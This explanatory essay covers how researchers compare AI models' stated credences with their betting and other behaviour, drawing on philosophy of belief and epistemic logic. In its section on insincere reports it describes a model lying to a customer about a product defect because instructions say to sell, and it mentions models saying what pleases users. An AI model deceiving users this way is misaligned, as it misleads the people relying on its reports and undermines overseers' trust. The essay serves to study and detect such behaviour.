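# How to tell whether an AI system's reported beliefs match its behaviour

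## What is compared when a report is checked against behaviour

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and writes more text. A farmer might ask one how likely rain is tomorrow and also let it decide whether to water the fields. The probability it gives is a report of what it believes, the decision is behaviour, and the two can be inconsistent. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have developed ways to detect such inconsistencies and look for their causes. Much of the method comes from the study of people, whose words and actions are both evidence of what they believe and sometimes conflict.

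The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a great deal of text and then on examples of good and bad answers. When the model is in use, the weights stay fixed, but the context, which is the text the model processes to produce an output, varies. The part of the context that a user or experimenter writes to get a response is the prompt. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Nothing from one conversation carries over to another unless a person or memory software copies it into the new context.

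Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, "take to be true". Believing something doesn't require actively thinking about it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in this sense. For now, "belief" can mean whatever state of the system its reports ought to describe. Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

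Experimenters can't observe a model's credence directly, so they need a procedure for obtaining it, called elicitation. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used three. First, they asked the model to state its credence as a number. Second, they sampled 100 answers to one question and counted how many agreed with the model's most probable answer. Third, they asked for only T or F and calculated the credence from the probabilities the model gave to those two tokens, as P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)). For example, a model that gives 0.56 to T and 0.24 to F has a credence of 0.70. The three methods can give different figures, and Pal and colleagues used several because the field has not settled on a best one.

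### A bet on rain

Suppose a system reports a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, then declines a bet that pays $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.7, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4, so the refusal may suggest that the system's real credence in rain is below one half.

The conclusion follows only if the system wants money and does not mind risk. Decision theorists use the word utility for how much an outcome is worth to an agent, and utility need not rise in proportion to dollars. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discuss Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century proposal that the utility of having n units of money is log(n), so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If an agent with this utility function has $100 and the stake is raised to $80, accepting the bet changes its expected utility by 0.7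 × ln(1.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.2), which is about −0.07. It should refuse, although the bet is worth $32 on average and its credence in rain is exactly what it reported. At a stake of $10, the change is about +0.035, so the agent should accept. Some other goal would have to explain a refusal at $10. A language model might refuse because it has no bank account, or because its training may have discouraged gambling.

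The same applies to actions other than bets. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. Any comparison of a report with an action therefore assumes something about goals, even if the experimenter doesn't state it. The experimenter must also limit which goals the assumption allows. Wilder, a computer scientist who works on these tests, points out in a 2026 blog post that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour.

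Pal and colleagues dealt with this by putting the goal into the prompt. They gave the model $100 to spend, told it to bet to maximise either money or the logarithm of money, and checked separately that it could do so. The check used a fair coin toss for which the market priced heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet the optimal amount every time, but Gemma, a small open model, backed the wrong side in two of four cases. A wrong bet by GPT-4o on a real question is therefore hard to attribute to bad arithmetic, though it could still occur because the model did not fully adopt the goal it was given. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) think it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a language model, and their formal tests on decisions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* do not assume one.

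A further assumption, easier to overlook, is that the credence stays the same between the report and the action. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a counterexample. Someone quite confident that they will buy no bets today should still not pay much for a bet on that proposition, since buying it makes the proposition false. The offer of a bet on rain may also be evidence about the weather, if the person offering it has seen a forecast. For a language model, the offer is also new text in the context, and any new text can change the output.

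### Four things that can go wrong

Grant that the experimenter has the goals right. A bad forecast or a strange choice can still have four quite different sources.

A report can match a system's behaviour even when the belief is false. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Five of the problems it described as open already had published solutions. Because the model both described these problems as open and put them on a list of open problems, comparing its description with its choice would not reveal the mistake.

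A report may misstate a belief by mistake. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Yet the spread of the models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so the stated confidence omits information the system has about its likely errors. If token probabilities are not beliefs either, as one could object, the example shows only that one signal is better than the other. A milder mistake is an error of scale. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consider a model that gives an event a 60% chance and rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Their results for weaker models suggest that such responses can sometimes track one underlying quantity, which different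 prompts convert into numbers differently.

The report may be insincere, since belief leads to assertion only where conditions favour sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion private. For language models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure lying separately from error. It asks several related questions to establish that a model holds a stable belief, then judges the model's other statements against that belief. If a model consistently answers that a product has a defect, but assures a customer that it has none because its instructions are to sell, it would count as lying even if the product has no defect.

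A system may also hold a belief and report it correctly, yet fail to act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b through a small text maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they examined, the model walked into a wall although, when questioned about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases are only an illustration, and the model was questioned in a separate run from the one in which it moved. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gives firmer evidence of what its models knew. They had to choose among slot-machine arms by first computing a score for each. Their written reasoning identified the right arm 89% of the time, but their choices did not reliably follow it, which the paper calls the knowing-doing gap. People can show a similar gap. Patients with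 Capgras delusion assert that an impostor has replaced a relative, but may go on living with the "impostor" without looking for the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion is not a belief at all, so whether a system counts as holding a belief it fails to act on depends on what one requires of a belief.

In the rain case, any of the faults except a false belief about the weather would explain the refusal. An agent whose only fault was a mistaken credence of 0.7 would still take the bet. The system may instead have a credence of 0.4 and say "70%" because it habitually overstates or because the user is hoping for rain. Or it may have a credence of 0.7 that doesn't affect how it responds to bets. An observer who sees only one report and one refusal can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

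A mismatch between report and behaviour can also arise by chance. Because outputs are sampled, a careful experimenter asks the same question many times before calling two answers inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow task, like those safety researchers build to study a particular fault, often did. The amount of noise to allow for therefore depends a good deal on which model is being tested.

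If the experimenter asks for a probability and a decision in the same context, the model can read the probability it gave and fit its decision to it. Yamin and colleagues put the two requests in separate contexts for this reason. Researchers who study people can rarely do the same, because a person who has just stated a belief remembers it.

### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

Consistency here means the match between a system's reports and its own actions, whether or not the reports fit the world. Most published work on the confidence of language models is about fit with the world, which can be measured as accuracy or calibration. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

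Accuracy and calibration are different things. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A stated probability of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and a human volunteer 70.5%, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.103 and 0.105. The human made more mistakes but was better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely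 successes from likely failures, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 0.617, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems that remained after an audit (0.103). Its forecasts still helped to rank the problems, since a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed about 71% of the time.

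None of these figures shows whether a system acts on its reports. Imagine a forecaster that gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, 70 of which turn out wet, and a 20% chance on another 100 days, 20 of which turn out wet. It is perfectly calibrated, so its points on a calibration chart would lie on the diagonal. Each day it must bet $10 at even odds on rain or dry weather, with the aim of making money. It bets on dry weather whenever it has said 70% and on rain whenever it has said 20%. It loses $400 on the first group of days and $600 on the second. The opposite bets would have earned $1,000.

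Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked each model for a probability on every question, and then had it bet against the site's own price. A model that puts an event at 60% when the market price is 45% should bet on yes. In every version of the test, each model's bets matched the side its report favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models' bets often matched less than half the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because each model bet the same way in the two versions (money and log money) on roughly 85 to 90% of questions.

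The model saw the market price only when it came to bet, and a sensible forecaster would move some way towards the price on seeing it. That could explain a smaller bet, but not a bet on the other side, unless the forecaster moved past the price.

Better calibration did not reliably go with better betting. When credences were read from token probabilities, the better-calibrated models acted on their reports somewhat less (rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25), but when credences were stated in words, the relation was weakly positive (0.25 and 0.11). Seven models are too few to read much into the signs of these correlations, but the results do rule out using a good calibration score in place of a consistency test. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models on other tasks and found that the most capable now behave largely as if a single degree of belief lay behind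 both their reports and their decisions.

### Why the comparison matters

Definitions of lying and deception refer to belief. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so an evaluator who cannot establish what the speaker believes will mistake honest errors for lies, or lies for honest errors. Safety evaluators also rely on reported beliefs when they ask a model what situation it thinks it is in, or what it expects an action to cause, and use the answer to predict what it will do. Wilder suggests that if concepts like belief do not usefully apply to language models, many questions about their "alignment" with human interests are ill-posed.

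Explaining and correcting a system's behaviour also depend on knowing its credence. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may place so high a value on the patient's time that it avoids asking more. A trustworthy report of its credence would let the developer distinguish these cases. Training the system to be less confident would help in the first case but might do very little in the second.

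## Deciding whether a system has beliefs, and which system has them

A developer who asks a medical system for its credence assumes that it has one. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, which affects what a tester should conclude when a system reports a 70% chance of rain and then declines a bet on rain at even odds.

### What makes something a belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming it has certain beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally, whatever goes on inside it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a version of this idea. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise the interpreter could never work out what the speaker believes. Lewis would also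 attribute to the speaker the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Dennett's version is close to how people already talk about software. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one tool when the project uses another, and who corrects the prompt to fix this. Attributions like this take no effort and often give useful predictions.

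Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue.

For an interpretationist, the report of 70% is more behaviour to explain, and the better interpretation is the one that better predicts the system's next answers and bets. If two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether that person believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house.

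Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. As a first attempt at a definition that covers people and machines, *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that an agent that believes a proposition is disposed to reason and act in ways that are rationally consistent with it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel emphasises that an agent can have only some of the relevant dispositions. Someone may sincerely say that the ice on a lake will hold and still refuse to step on it. If the rain system is like this, "Does it believe that rain is likely?" has no yes-or-no answer, and the accurate answer is to describe what it says and does in which circumstances. This avoids inventing a hidden fact, but it gives a tester little help in predicting what the system will do in a new kind of case.

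Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system. On their view, there is a fact about which explanation of the mismatch is right, and a tester may have to look inside the system to find it.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they edited the internal activity to encode a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using the information. Goldstein and Levinstein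 leave open whether such states guide action reliably enough to be beliefs.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts that a language model without surrounding software really knows anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". When asked about rain, it computes which words are likely to follow the question, and it can't check them against the weather. If Shanahan is right, the report and the refusal are each a likely continuation of a different text, and neither misstates a belief.

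Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. For example, understanding some physics would help a system predict the next word in a physics textbook. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about evolution, which selected humans for reproduction rather than truth but still produced creatures that track the truth in some domains. Likewise, a system trained only to predict words could do so by tracking the truth. This reply shows only that a next-word predictor could have beliefs, so evidence that one does has to come from experiments like the one on Othello-GPT.

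Goldstein and Levinstein are more concerned that a small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. In response, they suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lead the model to say things it doesn't believe.

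Testers don't have to settle whether a system has beliefs before they test it. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has when its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. A tester can therefore ask whether a system's reports and bets fit a single quasi-credence, or degree of quasi-belief. The tester still has to interpret the behaviour, which is difficult.

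### A definition that uses only behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief precisely enough for a computer to check it in a simple game. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition and call the notion "acceptance" to avoid claims about minds. An agent accepts a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. In symbols, a = a(φ) and a(φ) ≠ a(¬φ), where a is what the agent does, and a(φ) and a(¬φ) are what it would do on observing that φ is true or false, respectively. An agent therefore cannot accept both φ and its negation, since a would have to equal two different actions.

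Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, analyse a two-player war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It observes its strength, then defends or retreats. The target sees the move but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 for its preferred move, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

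In one equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but would score only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

Suppose the signaller is weak. It defends, and the target doesn't attack. The target would have held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target accepts that the signaller is strong, which is false.

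The signaller has observed its own weakness, but it defends whether it is weak or strong, so a(weak) = a(strong) and the second condition fails. Under the definition, it therefore has no belief about its own strength. Starace and colleagues state more generally that if an agent responds the same way whether a proposition is true or false, its belief about that proposition can't be identified from its behaviour. Changing the situation can help. If the target could no longer see the signaller's move, a weak signaller would have no reason to bluff, so it would retreat and reveal its belief.

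Acceptance is also too coarse to test a reported probability. Both types of signaller defend, so after seeing a defence the target should still have a credence of 0.9 that the signaller is strong. The expected score is equal to that credence for sparing the signaller and one minus it for attacking, so the target would spare the signaller at any credence above 0.5. A report of 60% would therefore match its behaviour in this game as well as a report of 90%. If the signaller is weak, the target counts as having a false belief, even though its evidence supports a credence of 0.9.

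### Beliefs and goals have to be inferred together

With enough choices, an observer can recover an exact credence. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known result of this kind in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. A bet on rain, for example, assigns a gain of $10 to rainy states and a loss of $10 to dry ones. Suppose an agent can rank all acts, and its ranking meets certain conditions. For instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, and its preference between two acts must not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Savage's theorem is that there is then exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function U, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

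expected utility of an act = sum over states s of P(s) × U(outcome of the act in s)

The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

Choices between bets can separate an agent's beliefs from its desires. Suppose one bet pays a dollar if it rains, and another pays a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn is red. An agent that wants the dollar should choose the bet it thinks more likely to pay, however much it values the dollar. If it prefers the bet on rain when 69 of the urn's 100 balls are red, and the bet on the urn when 71 are red, its credence in rain is about 0.7.

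The method assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state. If the prize were an umbrella, the agent might choose the bet on rain just because umbrellas are more useful on wet days. Savage's framework makes this assumption in general. Without it, the same choices would fit more than one probability function.

A single choice reveals much less. An agent that refuses the even bet on rain might have a credence of 0.4 in rain and weigh gains and losses equally. It might also have a credence of 0.7 but weigh a $10 loss more than about 2.3 times as heavily as a $10 gain.

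Researchers who study animals can usually make a good guess about the animals' goals, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer who knows what an animal wants can infer what it believes from what it does. They argue that for language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but that doesn't mean the model pursues that goal, just as animals don't think about maximising their genetic fitness.

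A tester also can't treat a system's beliefs as fixed while studying its goals, because a prompt may change what the system believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a context, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is some evidence that the original wording changed what Gemini believed rather than just starting a role-play. A tester who took Gemini's usual answer as its fixed belief would have classed its claims to be Qwen as lies.

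Conversation also gives a tester few actions to compare with a model's words. When a person's actions contradict what they say, the actions are often better evidence of what they believe. But a chatbot places a bet by writing text, and it is not obvious why that text should count for more than the probability it reported. Smith and colleagues think that software agents, which can take actions with real effects, may provide better evidence.

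Herrmann and Levinstein were more pessimistic about behaviour. Economists can reward people for honest forecasts with a payment based on the Brier score, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They also argued that models don't plan over long periods and have few ways to affect the world. That second argument is weaker now, since Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide an objective into smaller goals, write and debug code across several files, and try again when a plan fails. These agents get their goals from the user's prompt, which Goldstein and Levinstein say complicates treating the goals as the agent's own. This is partly an advantage for a tester, who knows the intended goal. But Savage's theorem needs a stable ranking of acts, and a model doesn't provide one if its choices change with the wording of the question.

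### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein put little trust in behaviour, so they propose looking inside the network, where researchers can read and alter every number. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that helps determine the output. They give four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

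Accuracy means that the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Attributing beliefs to a model is meant to explain why it performs well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since training data could mislead a model, but reasonableness is much harder to test. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. A probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with an accuracy of over 80% on common facts fell to between 40 and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

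Coherence requires the marks to obey logic or the laws of probability, at least approximately. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. The representation must also extend to sentences joined by words like "and". Without coherence, there would be no single view of the world to attribute to the model. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. For the same reason, coherence is too weak by itself. A representation of what is true in some imaginary world would pass, because those sentences are consistent with one another.

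Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same method should read the representation whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. They acknowledge that this requirement is partly for convenience. A model could keep track of truth differently for each subject, but researchers could then read its beliefs only where they already knew the answers, which is where they least need to read them. The pattern of activity that separates true from false seems to differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Uniformity alone would also be weak evidence of belief, because a representation of whether a sentence is in English could work for every subject without being a belief about any of them.

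The criterion of use is that the internal state guides the model's behaviour. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice. But use isn't enough to make a representation a belief. Models also use a representation of whether a noun is plural to choose between "is" and "are". Use is also hard to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

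A representation that meets all four criteria might still not capture the model's own beliefs. A model trained on human writing would benefit from representing what most people believe, and that representation could be fairly accurate, fairly coherent, readable across subjects and useful for predicting text. To tell it apart from the model's own beliefs, researchers would need cases where the model has good evidence that most people are wrong.

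### Model, instance or persona

If a chatbot gives a 70% chance of rain in one conversation and bets against rain in another, it has contradicted itself only if the same believer took part in both.

The system that has the beliefs could be an instance, which is the model together with one particular context, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model halfway through. He rejects the model itself, the fixed set of trained weights, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs would fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive parts of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

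Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to another model mid-conversation replaces the believer. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later, and these can include information that isn't in the text. In one experiment by Anthropic researchers, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line. If another model took over at that point, it would have to compute its own intermediate results from the text, and might plan a different rhyme. If the same model resumed on a different server, it would recompute almost exactly the same results. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher, argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the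 stored results also connect the steps.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether the beliefs might belong to a persona, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, like the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. A long conversation can move a model away from the assistant persona. In one conversation, the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored results from the model's own earlier turns by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters, without changing the text. After this change, the model called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that what a model reports about itself can depend on a stored persona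 as well as on the text of the conversation.

If personas hold beliefs, a single conversation can contain two believers, one after the other. This is a difficulty because the second would start with access to everything the first had stored. People usually say that Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, remained the same person, and one could likewise say that the instance remains the same believer when its persona changes. Alternatively, one persona might be a single believer across all the conversations it appears in. Then two users could tell it incompatible things about recent events, and it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin find this strange but not impossible, and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times.

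A role is shallower than a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. So a model that reports a Victorian belief while playing Charles Darwin has probably not acquired that belief.

The choice of believer changes how to interpret a standard test, in which researchers such as Yamin and colleagues ask for a probability and a decision in separate contexts. If each instance is a separate believer, the report comes from one believer and the decision from another. Comparing them is still informative, because both instances have the same weights and start from nearly the same text. But a mismatch would show that the two questions produce different credences, not that either instance acted against its own belief. If the believer is a persona that spans conversations, the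 same mismatch would be an inconsistency within one believer, provided both prompts bring out that persona. A tester can make the two instances more similar by copying one conversation at a chosen point, then asking for the report in one copy and the decision in the other.

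## Choosing a formal model of belief

Suppose a system reports a 70% chance of rain in one copy of a conversation and refuses an even $10 bet on rain in another. A tester needs a formal model of belief to describe what the system believes, but some models cannot represent certain mismatches between reports and behaviour. The older kind assumes that one body of beliefs guides everything an agent says and does, while a newer kind allows the agent to use different information in different situations.

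### Possible worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits the older kind of model to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who published it in 1962. In Hintikka's model, an agent's beliefs rule out some possible worlds and leave others open. A possible world is a complete way things could be, at least in the respects that matter to the problem. The agent believes a proposition if it is true in every open world.

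Logicians usually write this down as a Kripke model, which consists of a set of worlds, a list of what is true in each, and an accessibility relation. The relation is easiest to picture as arrows. An arrow runs from world w to world v if the agent's beliefs in w leave v open. With B for "the agent believes that", the rule is:

Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches.

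For example, a model might have three worlds. World 1 is rainy and cold, world 2 is rainy and warm, and world 3 is dry and warm. Each world has arrows to worlds 2 and 3 only. If world 1 is the actual world, the system believes that it will be warm, because both open worlds, 2 and 3, are warm. This belief is false because world 1 is cold. The system has no belief either way about rain, because one open world is rainy and the other is dry.

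The agent's beliefs at a world depend on the arrows that start at that world, so they can differ from world to world. A Kripke model can therefore represent beliefs about beliefs. BBp, "the agent believes that it believes p", is true at world 1 if Bp is true at both world 2 and world 3.

Caie's *Doxastic Logic* gives three standard conditions on the arrows, each of which guarantees an axiom. In the axioms, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

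| Condition | What it requires of the arrows | Axiom | What the axiom means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Every world has at least one arrow leaving it | D: Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both a proposition and its negation |
| Transitive | If arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u | 4: Bp → BBp | If the agent believes p, it believes that it does |
| Euclidean | If arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u | 5: ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If the agent lacks the belief that p, it believes that it lacks it |

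Axioms 4 and 5 are the introspection conditions. In every Kripke model, the agent believes all logical truths and everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Adding D, 4 and 5 to these principles gives KD45, the standard logic of belief. KD45 does not include Bp → p, so beliefs can be false, like the belief about warmth in the example.

### No mistakes about one's own beliefs

In KD45, an agent that believes that it believes p also believes p (BBp → Bp). To prove this, suppose that BBp is true and Bp is false. Because the agent doesn't believe p, axiom 5 implies that it believes that it doesn't believe p (B¬Bp). It then believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which contradicts axiom D.

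The opposite mistake is impossible too. If an agent believed p but also believed that it did not, axiom 4 would give BBp, which again conflicts with D. (Sentences that refer to themselves, like "I do not believe this sentence", raise separate problems.)

Without axiom 5, a system can believe that it has a belief it lacks. To see this in the three-world example, we can delete the arrows from world 2 to world 3 and from world 3 to itself. The remaining arrows from worlds 2 and 3 all lead to world 2, which is rainy, so in both worlds the system believes that it will rain. World 1 still has arrows to worlds 2 and 3, so there the system has no belief about rain but believes that it has one. The arrows are still serial and transitive, but no longer Euclidean.

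This matters because a tester who asks "Do you think it will rain?" is asking the system about its own belief. If KD45 described the system, the system could not be mistaken about that belief, so any mismatch would need another cause, such as insincerity or a poor choice of words. By choosing KD45, the tester would rule out such a mistake before looking at any evidence.

Caie treats KD45 as one of several idealisations, each useful for different purposes. On this view, a tester can drop axiom 5. Other philosophers have argued that the introspection conditions hold for every believer because of the nature of belief, a claim Caie considers quite controversial. Dropping the axiom allows for mistaken beliefs about beliefs, but it does not solve a second problem, which concerns wording.

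### Wording and logical omniscience

Bombay and Mumbai are the same city, but someone who doesn't know this may believe that it will rain in Bombay without believing that it will rain in Mumbai. Reports of belief are intensional, which means that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true report false.

Possible worlds can handle many such cases. In some of the worlds open to the person in the example, "Bombay" and "Mumbai" name different cities. Philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* gives a similar example. Someone walking around in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10°C but say they don't know whether it is warmer than 50°F, which is the same temperature, because they are unsure about the Fahrenheit scale.

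Logical equivalence is harder to handle. "It will rain or be windy" and "It will not be both dry and calm" are true in exactly the same worlds, so in a Kripke model, anyone who believes one believes the other. Logical and mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent believes all of them. This is the problem of logical omniscience. If any of the open conjectures that ChatGPT listed for Khaitan and colleagues is true, a logically omniscient agent would already believe it.

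Adding probabilities to the model doesn't help if each world simply gets a share of the total. Suppose a system gives "It will rain or be windy" a probability of 70% and "It will not be both dry and calm" a probability of 55%. No assignment of probabilities to worlds can produce both numbers, because the two sentences are true in the same worlds. A language model's answers can depend heavily on wording, so a tester will often find conflicts like this.

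Ignorance about words explains only some failures. In another of Schwarz's examples, a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake one move at a time using only facts the player already knew, but the player had not put those facts together.

### Plausibility and awareness

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* extends possible-worlds models with an ordering of sets of worlds by plausibility. An agent believes p if it knows that p is more plausible than its negation. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore have different beliefs if their orderings differ. In one example, an agent is looking for a fault in a circuit, and the readings fit a failure of component X1 alone, or of X2 together with one of two other components. If the agent considers fewer failures more plausible, it believes that X1 has failed.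 If it has no view on how one failure compares with two different ones, it believes only that one of the three explanations is right.

Friedman and Halpern restrict the plausibility ordering so that an agent that believes two things also believes both together. Reading "more plausible" as "more than 50% probable" would not guarantee this. If rain and wind are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is only 0.49, so an agent would believe each will happen but not that both will. Friedman and Halpern prove that under two further natural conditions, belief obeys exactly the axioms of KD45. Their approach helps with assumptions that an agent may later withdraw, such as "the corridor is clear". But under those conditions the agent is still logically omniscient and can't be wrong about its own beliefs.

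Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 awareness models deal with logical omniscience more directly. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that each world in these models has a list of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent believes a sentence only if it is on the list and true in every open world. "It will rain or be windy" can be on the list when the equivalent sentence "It will not be both dry and calm" is not, so the agent can believe one without the other.

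Awareness models also allow mistakes about one's own beliefs. Suppose every open world is rainy and has "It will rain" on its list, but the list in the actual world contains only "I believe that it will rain". The agent then believes that it believes it will rain, but doesn't believe that it will rain.

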